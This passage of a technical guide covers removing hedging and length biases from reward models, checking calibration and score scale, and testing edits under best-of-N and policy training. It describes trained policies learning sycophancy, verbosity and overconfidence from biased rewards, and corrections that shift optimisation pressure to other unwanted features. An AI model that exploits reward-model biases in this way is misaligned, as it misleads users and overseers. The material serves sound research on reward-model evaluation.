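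For another control, the developer swaps the labels in a random half of the contrast pairs, so that the direct answer counts as the hedged one, and recomputes the difference of means. The shift due to hedging cancels, leaving only chance variation among the questions. Neither control should close the gap between hedged and direct answers as reliably as the real direction does. Fein and colleagues found small losses of accuracy, which is reassuring, but they report no control of this kind, so these losses don't show how specific the directions are.

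### The same ranking on a smaller scale

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it does not measure changes in the size of the scores. The next table gives the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench2. The combined edit in this table covers length, position and hedging.

| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after hedging edit | Gap after combined edit | Accuracy before → after hedging edit |
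|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.004 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 | 3.03 | 2.95 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | 7.64 | 5.52 | 85.4% → 86.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | 2.95 | 2.54 | 79.8% → 79.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 | 89.4% → 89.3% |

Skywork-Llama-8B's scores are unusually large. In Skywork's own example, a correct solution to a problem about sharing apples scores 23.0 and a wrong one scores 3.6. Removing one direction from the model shrank the average gap between better and rejected answers from 20.22 to 5.23, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Almost all of the shrinkage came from the better answers, whose average score fell from 18.06 to 3.34, while the average for rejected answers rose only from −2.16 to −1.89.

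Fein and colleagues regard the narrower gaps as consistent with a successful repair, since a bias can inflate or deflate scores based on surface features. That may explain part of the narrowing, but three quarters of the gap is a lot to attribute to a hedging direction. Perhaps the better answers in RewardBench2 are worded much more directly than the others. Or the direction may overlap with the model's representation of a good answer, in which case the edit removed task signal that the rest of the hidden state duplicated. Comparing the gaps for pairs of equally direct answers would help distinguish these two explanations.

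The confidence interval around the average gap narrowed from about ±0.60 to about ±0.17, so the spread of the gaps shrank almost as much as their average. This suggests that the ranking didn't change because the edit divided every gap by roughly the same number, close to 4, which can't change which answer is ahead.

Shrinking the score gaps changes the Bradley–Terry probabilities. A lead of 4 points corresponds to a 98% chance that a judge prefers the leading answer. If that lead shrinks by a factor of 3.87, as the average gap does in Skywork-Llama-8B, it becomes 1.03 points and the probability drops to 74%.

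The smaller probability may well be the more accurate one. At the original scale, an average gap of 20.22 corresponds to about one chance in 600 million that a judge would prefer the other answer, but the model ranks about one item in ten wrongly. So a collapse in scale is not always a fault, and it does not affect best-of-N.

### What a smaller scale does to training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does depend on scale. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result that the policy which maximises this objective is

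$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The scores $r$ affect training only through $r/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Multiplying all the scores by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. If an edit shrinks the scores to 26% of their former size, training proceeds as if the penalty were 3.87 times as strong.

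For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the better answer scores 4 points higher, and $\beta = 2$. The optimal policy gives the better answer $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. After the shrinkage, the ratio falls to $e^{0.52} \approx 1.7$ and the better answer's share to 63%.

Shrinking the scores can make a useless edit look effective. A policy trained on the shrunken scores stays closer to the starting model, so if training normally makes the policy more overconfident, it will end up less overconfident than it would have with the original scores, even if the edit did nothing about the bias. It will also have learned less of everything else. A developer who compares policies trained before and after an edit with the same $\beta$ is therefore changing both how the reward model ranks responses and the scale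 of its scores. Some training code rescales the rewards to a standard spread, which undoes a uniform change of scale, but many setups use the raw scores.

The repair is to multiply the edited head by a constant:

1. Take held-out pairs that played no part in finding the direction or choosing the strength.
2. Measure a typical gap between the better and the worse answer before the edit and after it.
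3. Divide the first by the second to get $c$.
4. Multiply the edited head $w'$ by $c$, and check the result on further pairs.

In the first step, it is safer to use pairs in which the correct and incorrect answers have identical wording, such as "The answer is …" for both, so that $c$ restores the original gap between right and wrong answers. If the developer uses ordinary answers, part of their original gap came from the bonus for confident wording that the edit was meant to remove, so restoring all of it would give the task signal more weight than it had originally. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a version of bias removal that corrects for scale.

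A single constant $c$ cannot correct a change of scale that differs between kinds of prompt. If score gaps stay the same on maths questions but shrink by a factor of four on chat, training will emphasise maths whatever the value of $c$. The developer should therefore compute $c$ separately for each kind of prompt and look for large differences.

### Do the score gaps predict preferences?

"Calibration" has two meanings for a reward model. The first is whether the probability implied by the gap between two answers' scores matches how often the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one. The second applies to answers that state their own confidence, and is whether the reward model gives higher scores to high stated confidence mainly where that confidence is justified. Multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the first kind of calibration but does not change which confidence statement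 scores higher.

Bradley–Terry training constrains only the gaps between scores, so a single score can't be calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that an application that needs a probability for one answer must add a step that converts scores into probabilities. The gaps are calibrated if, for example, among all pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of being preferred, that answer is preferred 80% of the time.

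To measure this, the developer groups held-out pairs by the probability the model gives to the answer it favours, and compares the average probability in each group with the share of pairs the model got right. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_k - \text{predicted}_k\,\big|.$$

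The table shows an invented reward model with 1,000 pairs in three groups. The last three columns give the predicted probability at the original scale, after an edit that shrinks every gap to a third of its size, and after one that shrinks every gap to a tenth.

| Score gap | Pairs | Share right | Predicted, original gaps | Predicted, gaps ÷ 3 | Predicted, gaps ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 58% | 73% | 58% | 52% |
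| 3 | 400 | 73% | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| 6 | 300 | 88% | 99.8% | 88% | 65% |
| ECE | | | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The model ranks 73% of the pairs correctly in every column, because its rankings never change. At the original scale it is very overconfident. Dividing the gaps by 3 makes it almost perfectly calibrated, and dividing them by 10 makes it about as underconfident as it was overconfident at the original scale. An edit can therefore improve calibration just by shrinking the gaps, so a lower ECE is not evidence that the edit removed a bias.

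The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the number $T$ that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs. In the example, $T$ would be about 3. $T$ serves a different purpose from the constant $c$ of the previous section, which restores the old strength of training, so a developer can train with $c$ and report probabilities with $T$. To compare calibration fairly before and after an edit, the developer should fit $T$ separately for each version, so that any remaining difference is not due to scale.

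A model that predicted 73% for every pair in the example would have an ECE of zero, even though it would give no useful information about individual pairs. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises such a model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models for control tasks, reports both measures, with ten bins for the ECE. In its dataset the preferred item always comes second, so its calibration diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Grouping pairs by the answer the model favours, as above, gives results that don't depend on the order of the answers within each pair.

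Calibration also depends on the judges and the answers used to measure it. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines it for a target population of people and a reference distribution of comparisons, and notes that it may not hold for another distribution. If the judges who produced the held-out labels like confident wording, a good edit will look worse calibrated on those labels, just as it will look less accurate. Labels from an answer key don't have this problem. A value of $T$ fitted on short factual answers may also be wrong for long medical ones.

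An overall ECE can hide the error the developer set out to fix, because that error may affect only a small part of the dataset. Before the edit, a reward model may assign far too high a probability to a direct wrong answer beating a hedged right one, but most datasets contain few such pairs. It is better to compute the ECE separately for pairs in which the better answer is more hedged, less hedged or equally hedged. Fein and colleagues do not report the ECE of the score gaps, so there are no published figures on how these edits affect it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends evaluating reward models by held-out pairwise accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour.

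### Does the favoured confidence track correctness?

Fein and colleagues measured the calibration of stated confidence. For each question, they checked whether the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which version scored best. Their measure is the Spearman rank correlation between the confidence level that scored best and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first.

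This correlation measures whether the reward model favours statements of high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on questions it can't, which is not quite what "calibration" suggests. The statement is always attached to a correct answer, so a model that recognised every correct answer would favour "high" each time, and the correlation would be undefined because the model's preference never varied. The measure is still useful because, if the reward model doesn't favour low confidence on the questions it can't answer, a policy trained on its scores will learn to state high confidence everywhere.

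Before the edit, a strong preference for "high" can obscure this pattern. Fein and colleagues built directions for the three confidence levels, made them orthogonal with Gram–Schmidt, and nulled them at three strengths. The confidence intervals are at most ±0.009.

| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | **0.386** | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | **0.146** | −0.000 |
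| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | **0.332** | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | **0.353** | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | **0.037** |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for both Skywork-Qwen models and gave Skywork-Qwen-8B the highest value of all. For the two Llama models, full removal removed most of a correlation that was already fairly good, and half removal worked best. Fein and colleagues write that a suitable strength gives a significant increase for every model, but the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B, from 0.350 to 0.353, is well within the margin of error, so a developer has no reason to apply this edit to that model. DeBERTa shows almost no correlation at any strength, as expected, because its answers are close to guesses.

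A small calculation suggests why full removal suits some models. Suppose a reward model prefers "high" to "low" by 5 points on questions it can answer and by 3 on the others, an average of 4. It favours "high" every time, so the correlation with correctness is zero or undefined. If nulling removes only the average bonus, the preference becomes $4(1-\alpha) \pm 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is +1 on the questions it can answer and −1 on the rest, so the favoured level matches correctness on every question. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the edit overshoots, and the model favours "low" every time. The Skywork-Qwen models roughly follow this pattern.

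By the same reasoning, the Llama models should also do best near full removal, but they don't. Fein and colleagues suggest that in models without a strong bias, confidence statements are tied to the model's actual confidence, so the edit removes useful information along with the preference. In the example, the useful ±1 would also lie along the removed direction, and full removal would delete it. But if all of it lay there, overshooting would reverse it and give a clearly negative correlation at $\alpha = 1.5$, which neither model shows. Probably only part of it lies along that direction.

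This explanation is an inference from four numbers per model. The two Llama models started with the highest correlations, which fits the idea that they were less biased. But they also share a base model, so something else about Llama could be responsible. The developer could check by measuring how many points higher "high" scores than "low" on average at each edit strength, separately for questions the model gets right and wrong. If the edit removes only an unwanted bonus, both averages should fall by the same amount. If it removes useful information, the difference between them should shrink.

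### Choosing the strength on separate data

The best strength differs between models, so the developer has to choose it from data, and that data must be separate from the data used for the final report. The highest of several noisy results is usually high partly by chance. Fein and colleagues describe no separate set for this choice, so the best value in each row makes the method look slightly better than it is.

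Luck has little effect in their case because they had about 27,000 questions. The standard error of each correlation is around 0.004, so the best of four equally good strengths would, on average, look better than it is by at most about 0.004. With 500 questions, the standard error would be about 0.045, and luck alone could produce an apparent gain too large for most developers to ignore.

Even with a larger sample, the chosen strength may suit only these questions and this phrasing. Half removal could be best for AllenAI-Llama-8B on multiple-choice questions with "confidence: high" at the end, but wrong for medical answers that say "I'm fairly sure". So the final test should use other questions and, if possible, other ways of stating confidence. The developer should run that test only once, after fixing both the strength and the scale. Trying more strengths between 0 and 1 beforehand would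 also help, since any of the models might do better at a value between 0.5 and 1.

### Length on other kinds of prompt

As the section on finding the direction described, the length direction built from maths solutions transferred well to RewardBench2 for DeBERTa, but its effect on AllenAI-Llama-8B was doubtful. The table shows the rank correlations between score and length for these two models alongside the results for the three Skywork models.

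| Reward model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | −0.544 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | +0.038 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | +0.009 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | +0.031 |

In all four newer models, the correlation moved further from zero. Fein and colleagues treat the three Skywork changes as insignificant because the confidence intervals before and after the edit overlap, but overlap is a weak test when both correlations come from the same answers. One of the numbers for Skywork-Llama-8B must also be a misprint, since the published correlation after the edit, 0.305, lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.298.

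The accuracy figures are another reason to doubt this edit. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest increase in correlation, and the length edit also reduced its accuracy by 1.9 points, the largest loss among the four newer models. On maths, the same edit had raised its accuracy on verbose correct solutions by 19 points.

A more direct test of harm is to split the benchmark by whether the better answer is longer or shorter than its strongest rival, and report accuracy for each part. If the edit helps when the better answer is longer and hurts by as much when it is shorter, it has only replaced one preference with its opposite. For confident wording, the equivalent is to split the items by whether the better answer is more hedged or more direct, using prompts like those the reward model will score.

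## Testing under best-of-N selection and policy training

The tests so far score a fixed list of answers. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning search for answers with high scores, so they can find kinds of answer that no test set contains. Suppose an edited reward model gives very high scores to one kind of flawed answer, which makes up 1% of what the policy writes. If the flaw were equally rare in a benchmark, it would barely change the benchmark score. Best-of-N would select a flawed answer about 47% of the time with 64 samples, because the chance that at least one has the flaw is $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$. With 256 samples, this rises to 92%. Training can be worse, because each update makes the flawed answers more common.

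A good benchmark result doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy.

### Nulling length under best-of-64

Fein and colleagues tested their length edit, but not their hedging edit, under best-of-64 selection. They used the length direction built from AlpacaEval answers and had each reward model choose among 64 answers to each of 512 other AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, they calculated the correlation between score and length across the 64 answers. They also estimated a length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the edited model's choice to the unedited model's if the two were equally long. A rate of 50% means no change.

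For comparison, they ran the same test on a correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how scores vary with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After nulling | After calibration | Win rate, nulling | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
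| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |

Nulling moved all five correlations towards zero and cut their average size from 0.10 to 0.04. The win rate was above 50% for four of the five models, though only DeBERTa gained more than two points.

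AllenAI-Llama-8B was the exception. Its correlation also moved towards zero, but the edit made its choices worse, with a win rate of only 46.2%. This is possibly because the direction came from the longest and shortest of 64 answers by a very small language model. The longest answers may often be repetitive, in which case the reward model's slight penalty on them was useful. Calibration pushed this model's correlation the other way, to −0.099, and lowered its win rate too. A correlation near zero is therefore not enough to show that a reward model chooses better answers.

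On GSM8K maths questions, Fein and colleagues could check the chosen answers against an answer key. They generated 64 solutions to each question with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fitted both corrections on 512 questions and tested them on 807 others.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After nulling | After calibration | Accuracy before | Accuracy, nulling | Accuracy, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
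| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |

Nulling raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which got 29 more questions right. The other four models' scores each changed by at most two questions.

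The newer models had almost no length preference to remove in the best-of-N test, although AllenAI-Llama-8B had lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was padded to several times its usual length. The small policy's solutions probably vary much less in length, so the preference rarely affects which one is selected. A best-of-N result therefore applies to the policy that wrote the answers, and another policy could expose a preference that this one did not.

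### Correlations pooled across prompts

Huang and colleagues' calibration looks much better when all the prompts are pooled than when answers are compared within each prompt. On the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when pooled, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. The reward model has no length preference within either prompt, but the pooled data show a strong upward trend of about 0.47 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.47 points lower than the shorter one. The correction removes the pooled correlation but creates a preference for short answers within each prompt, which affects best-of-N because it selects among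 answers to the same prompt.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the trend. In the example, this removes all the differences in score, so the correction is zero. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of centred correction.

They also present the results for both length corrections as evidence that a correction can pass a fixed test and fail under selection. Their figures match those of Fein and colleagues, and the two groups share members, so this isn't an independent replication.

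### Training policies with an edited reward model

Unlike best-of-N, which selects among answers the policy already gives, training changes which answers it gives. Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer by training policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They trained each of two policies twice, once with the original RM-Mistral-7B reward model and once with a version that had received several BiasReducer corrections. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the policies' answers for quality (from 1 to 10), unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

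| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
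| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. Training with the edited version prevented most or all of these increases. Quality was higher with the edited version for Qwen3-4B and almost the same for Llama-3.2-3B. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern for best-of-N selection with 16, 64 and 256 answers.

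This is the most direct evidence that editing a reward head can improve a trained policy, but it has important limits. All the ratings come from one language model, which may have its own preference for brevity. The main results don't include correctness or stated confidence, so they can't show whether the edit made either policy more overconfident. RM-Mistral-7B was also a favourable choice, because the combined corrections raised its accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict from 20.3% to 56.1%, the largest gain among the five reward models. The effect on policies trained with the others may be smaller.

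### How removing one preference can strengthen another

Bias substitution occurs when removing one unwanted preference leads the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to correlations among the features that a reward model favours, and they use their simplest mathematical model to show how it works.

Suppose the score depends on an answer's length $\phi_1$, confident wording $\phi_2$ and correctness $\phi_3$:

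$$r = a\,\phi_1 + b\,\phi_2 + w\,\phi_3.$$

Only correctness matters to the true reward. Among the starting policy's answers, the features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $c = (a, b, w)$, the formula for the optimal policy from the previous section gives a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,c^\top\phi\Big),$$

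and completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with mean $\Sigma c/\beta$ and the same covariance matrix.

Removing the length bonus changes $a$ to 0. The average of each feature then changes by $-a/\beta$ times its covariance with length:

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{a\rho}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{correctness}} = -\frac{a\sigma}{\beta}.$$

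Here $\rho$ is the covariance of length with confident wording, and $\sigma$ is the covariance of length with correctness. If hedged answers tend to be longer, $\rho$ is negative, so removing a length bonus makes the policy's wording more confident.

In this model, removing the preference for long answers raises confidence because that preference had also favoured hedging. The size of the rise doesn't depend on $b$, the bonus for confident wording. A reward model that also favours confidence will start from a higher level, but the edit adds the same amount. Lamparth and colleagues instead describe the change as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence.

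By the same formula, removing a bonus $b$ for confident wording in the running case changes average length by $-b\rho/\beta$, which is positive when hedged answers are longer. A developer who nulls the hedging direction should therefore expect longer answers and check whether they are also better.

Correlations of this kind exist in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore also reward this form of sycophancy. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, sycophancy had no reliable association with length, so the correlation depends on how one measures sycophancy.

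### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies: $\pi$, trained with the original score, and $\pi'$, trained with the corrected one. They calculate the change in the average of each unwanted feature $\phi_j$ and in the average true reward $R$:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R].$$

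| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op (the correction has no useful effect) | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection here means that the true reward fell without a change in any other unwanted feature, which is a narrower meaning than reversing a preference. The correction may have been too strong, or the feature may have contained useful information. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker corrections. If a weaker correction raises the true reward, the original was too strong, but if every strength lowers it, the feature was probably useful.

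Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on the data used to estimate the correction. For example, a correction estimated from human judgments might succeed while one estimated from a language model's judgments causes substitution.

The definition of substitution covers changes in either direction. If a length correction also made the policy less sycophantic, it would be labeled a contaminated success at best, even though less sycophancy is welcome. A developer should therefore record the direction of each change as well as the label.

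### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A correction can pass a test on fixed data by construction. Suppose a developer fits the reward score to a list of features by least squares and subtracts the length term. Refitting the corrected score on the same data gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This result suggests a clean removal regardless of what happens when a policy trains on the corrected score.

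Lamparth and colleagues prove a much more general result about every measure that depends only on the original scores, corrected scores, true rewards and features in a fixed test distribution. These measures include ranking accuracy, win rate, calibration and any combination of them. They show that there are four cases with identical values on all such measures but different outcomes: successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

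The cases, constructed using the formulas above, differ only in the starting policy. Every row of the table uses $a = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$, and the same reward model, correction and test set.

| Covariance of length with confidence, $\rho$ | Covariance of length with correctness, $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful mitigation |
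| −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

The missing information is about the policy's answers, so neither a larger test set nor the true reward of every test answer would help.

The theorem doesn't show that substitution is common, or that fixed tests are useless for finding other faults. It also assumes the test set stays fixed while the starting policy varies. If the test answers came from the starting policy, the four cases would produce different data. A developer who also knew the true rewards could then, in principle, predict the trained policy's averages by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. In practice, a few high-scoring answers would dominate the average, so running the selection or training is more reliable.

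A second theorem states that measuring the features and the true reward under both policies is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. The condition is hard to meet because the developer needs a way to measure the true reward and a complete list of the unwanted features.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to meet this standard. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the policy by some measure, but no one reported how the other unwanted features changed. For the remaining 13, no one measured the policy's true reward. Many of these corrections may still work, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that substitution occurred.

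### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution in a full training run. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. From each score they subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens $n$ in the answer:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}.$$

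The experiment used four training runs with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths (0, 4 and 8). The runs at strength 0 had no penalty and serve as the baseline. TriviaQA contains factual questions with free-form answers, while MMLU is multiple-choice. The AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
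|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also stated higher confidence, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. It answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, while its MMLU accuracy did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction successful. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

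The rise in confidence fits the correlated-features explanation. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, so including it lowers the reward by about 0.8 points under the strongest penalty. This adds to the reward model's existing tendency to score hedged responses lower.

The loss of accuracy is the larger effect, and it may have happened mostly because the answers got shorter, which left less room to work towards the right answer or to mention it at all. If so, the policy would have become less accurate even if its confidence had stayed constant. The result still counts as harmful substitution, because confidence changed and accuracy fell, and the definition doesn't require one to have caused the other. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

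This experiment used an explicit penalty, whereas nulling and BiasReducer remove directions from the reward head's input, and Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts a trend in measured length. Nulling at full strength stops when the average gap between the contrast texts reaches zero, but a penalty can keep pushing answers to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues chose their penalty strengths in advance and did not match them to the reward model's preference for length, so the strongest one may resemble nulling with a removal strength well above 1.

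None of these experiments shows substitution after a direction is removed. The drop in AllenAI-Llama-8B's win rate could come from substitution or overcorrection, but Fein and colleagues did not report how confidence or sycophancy changed in the selected answers. Lamparth and colleagues' theory applies to any correction that reduces the score's dependence on a feature in the test data, so nulling carries the same risk in principle. No one has measured how large that risk is for hedging.

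### A protocol for testing an edit

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies from different model families, under best-of-N or a short training run. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For an edit that removes a hedging penalty, a developer could put this into practice as follows:

1. Fix the direction, the removal strength and the scale of the edited scores before the test begins.
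2. Choose two starting policies, such as one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family.
3. Have each policy write 64 answers to several hundred held-out questions with known answers, and to prompts typical of the reward model's intended use.
4. Select one answer per prompt with the original reward model, one with the edited model and one at random. The random choice shows how the policy behaves without selection.
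5. Measure correctness against the answer key instead of asking another reward model.
6. Measure hedging and stated confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers. The edit should reduce confident errors without adding many needless hedges to correct answers.
7. Measure length, and measure agreement with the user on questions where the user suggests a right or a wrong answer.
8. If the results are good, train each policy briefly with the original and edited reward models, using several random seeds, and repeat the measurements.

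As with the non-inferiority test for ranking accuracy, the developer should set an acceptable margin for each measure beforehand. Several hundred questions may be too few to rule out a two-point loss, and a few training runs will usually rule out only large changes.

Passing the test rules out substitution only among the features the developer measured. To look for others, the developer can read a sample of the answers on which the two reward models disagree most. These might reveal an unmeasured feature, such as heavier formatting or more flattery, that the developer can measure in the next round.

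## When to correct the score or retrain instead

Subtracting a direction requires access to the reward head or hidden states, so a company that buys scores from a closed model can't do it. It also works well only if most of the preference lies along one or a few directions. Subtraction did little to reduce the preference for length in Skywork-Llama-8B, and it failed to remove the preference for agreement with the user. The alternatives are to correct the scores afterward or to retrain the reward model with an objective that discourages the preference.

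### Correcting the score

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature, such as the answer's length in characters. They estimate the bias from the scores themselves:

1. Collect a large set of scored answers and measure the length of each.
2. To estimate the typical score at a given length, take a fixed fraction of the answers, those closest to that length.
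3. Fit a straight line to their scores, giving the closest answers the most weight, and read off its value at that length.
4. Reduce the weight of answers far from the line and refit several times, so that a few unusual scores have little influence.
5. Subtract the estimate from the answer's score.

If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $\hat r(c)$ is the typical score at length $c$, the corrected lead is

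$$(r_1 - r_2) - \big(\hat r(c_1) - \hat r(c_2)\big).$$

Suppose a 400-word answer scores 3.6 and a 200-word answer scores 2.9. If the typical scores at those lengths are 3.1 and 2.0, length alone predicts a lead of 1.1 points for the longer answer. Its actual lead is 0.7, so after the correction it trails by 0.4. Because each fit is local, the estimated trend can rise up to some length and then fall, which a fixed penalty per word could not match.

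The method needs enough answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. It also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to length on average. When the method is applied to confident wording instead of length, this last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers 4 extra points and confident wording 1 extra point, and that 80% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones are correct. Confident answers then score $1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.2$ points more on average. Subtracting all 2.2 points removes the unwanted bonus but also 1.2 points that came from correctness, so a confident answer now scores 1.2 points less than an equally correct hedged one. A developer with an answer key can avoid this by estimating the gap separately among correct and incorrect answers. If there is no answer key, Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only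 part of the estimated bias.

On RewardBench, the local regression raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.0 to +9.2. (The paper's text gives this average for a variant that also applies a fixed length penalty, but the chart appears to show it for the regression alone.) A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to train policies. They scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts with two reward models, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a training pair for DPO. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, corrected scores raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points compared with the original scores. The fixed penalty raised it by 3 to 8 points.

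These results look better than the best-of-64 comparison in the previous section, where the same correction often created a preference for short answers. One likely reason is that both reward models in the DPO experiment were strongly biased towards length, according to Huang and colleagues, whereas most models in the best-of-64 test had little length preference within a prompt. A correction estimated across prompts can help when the bias is large and do harm when it is small.

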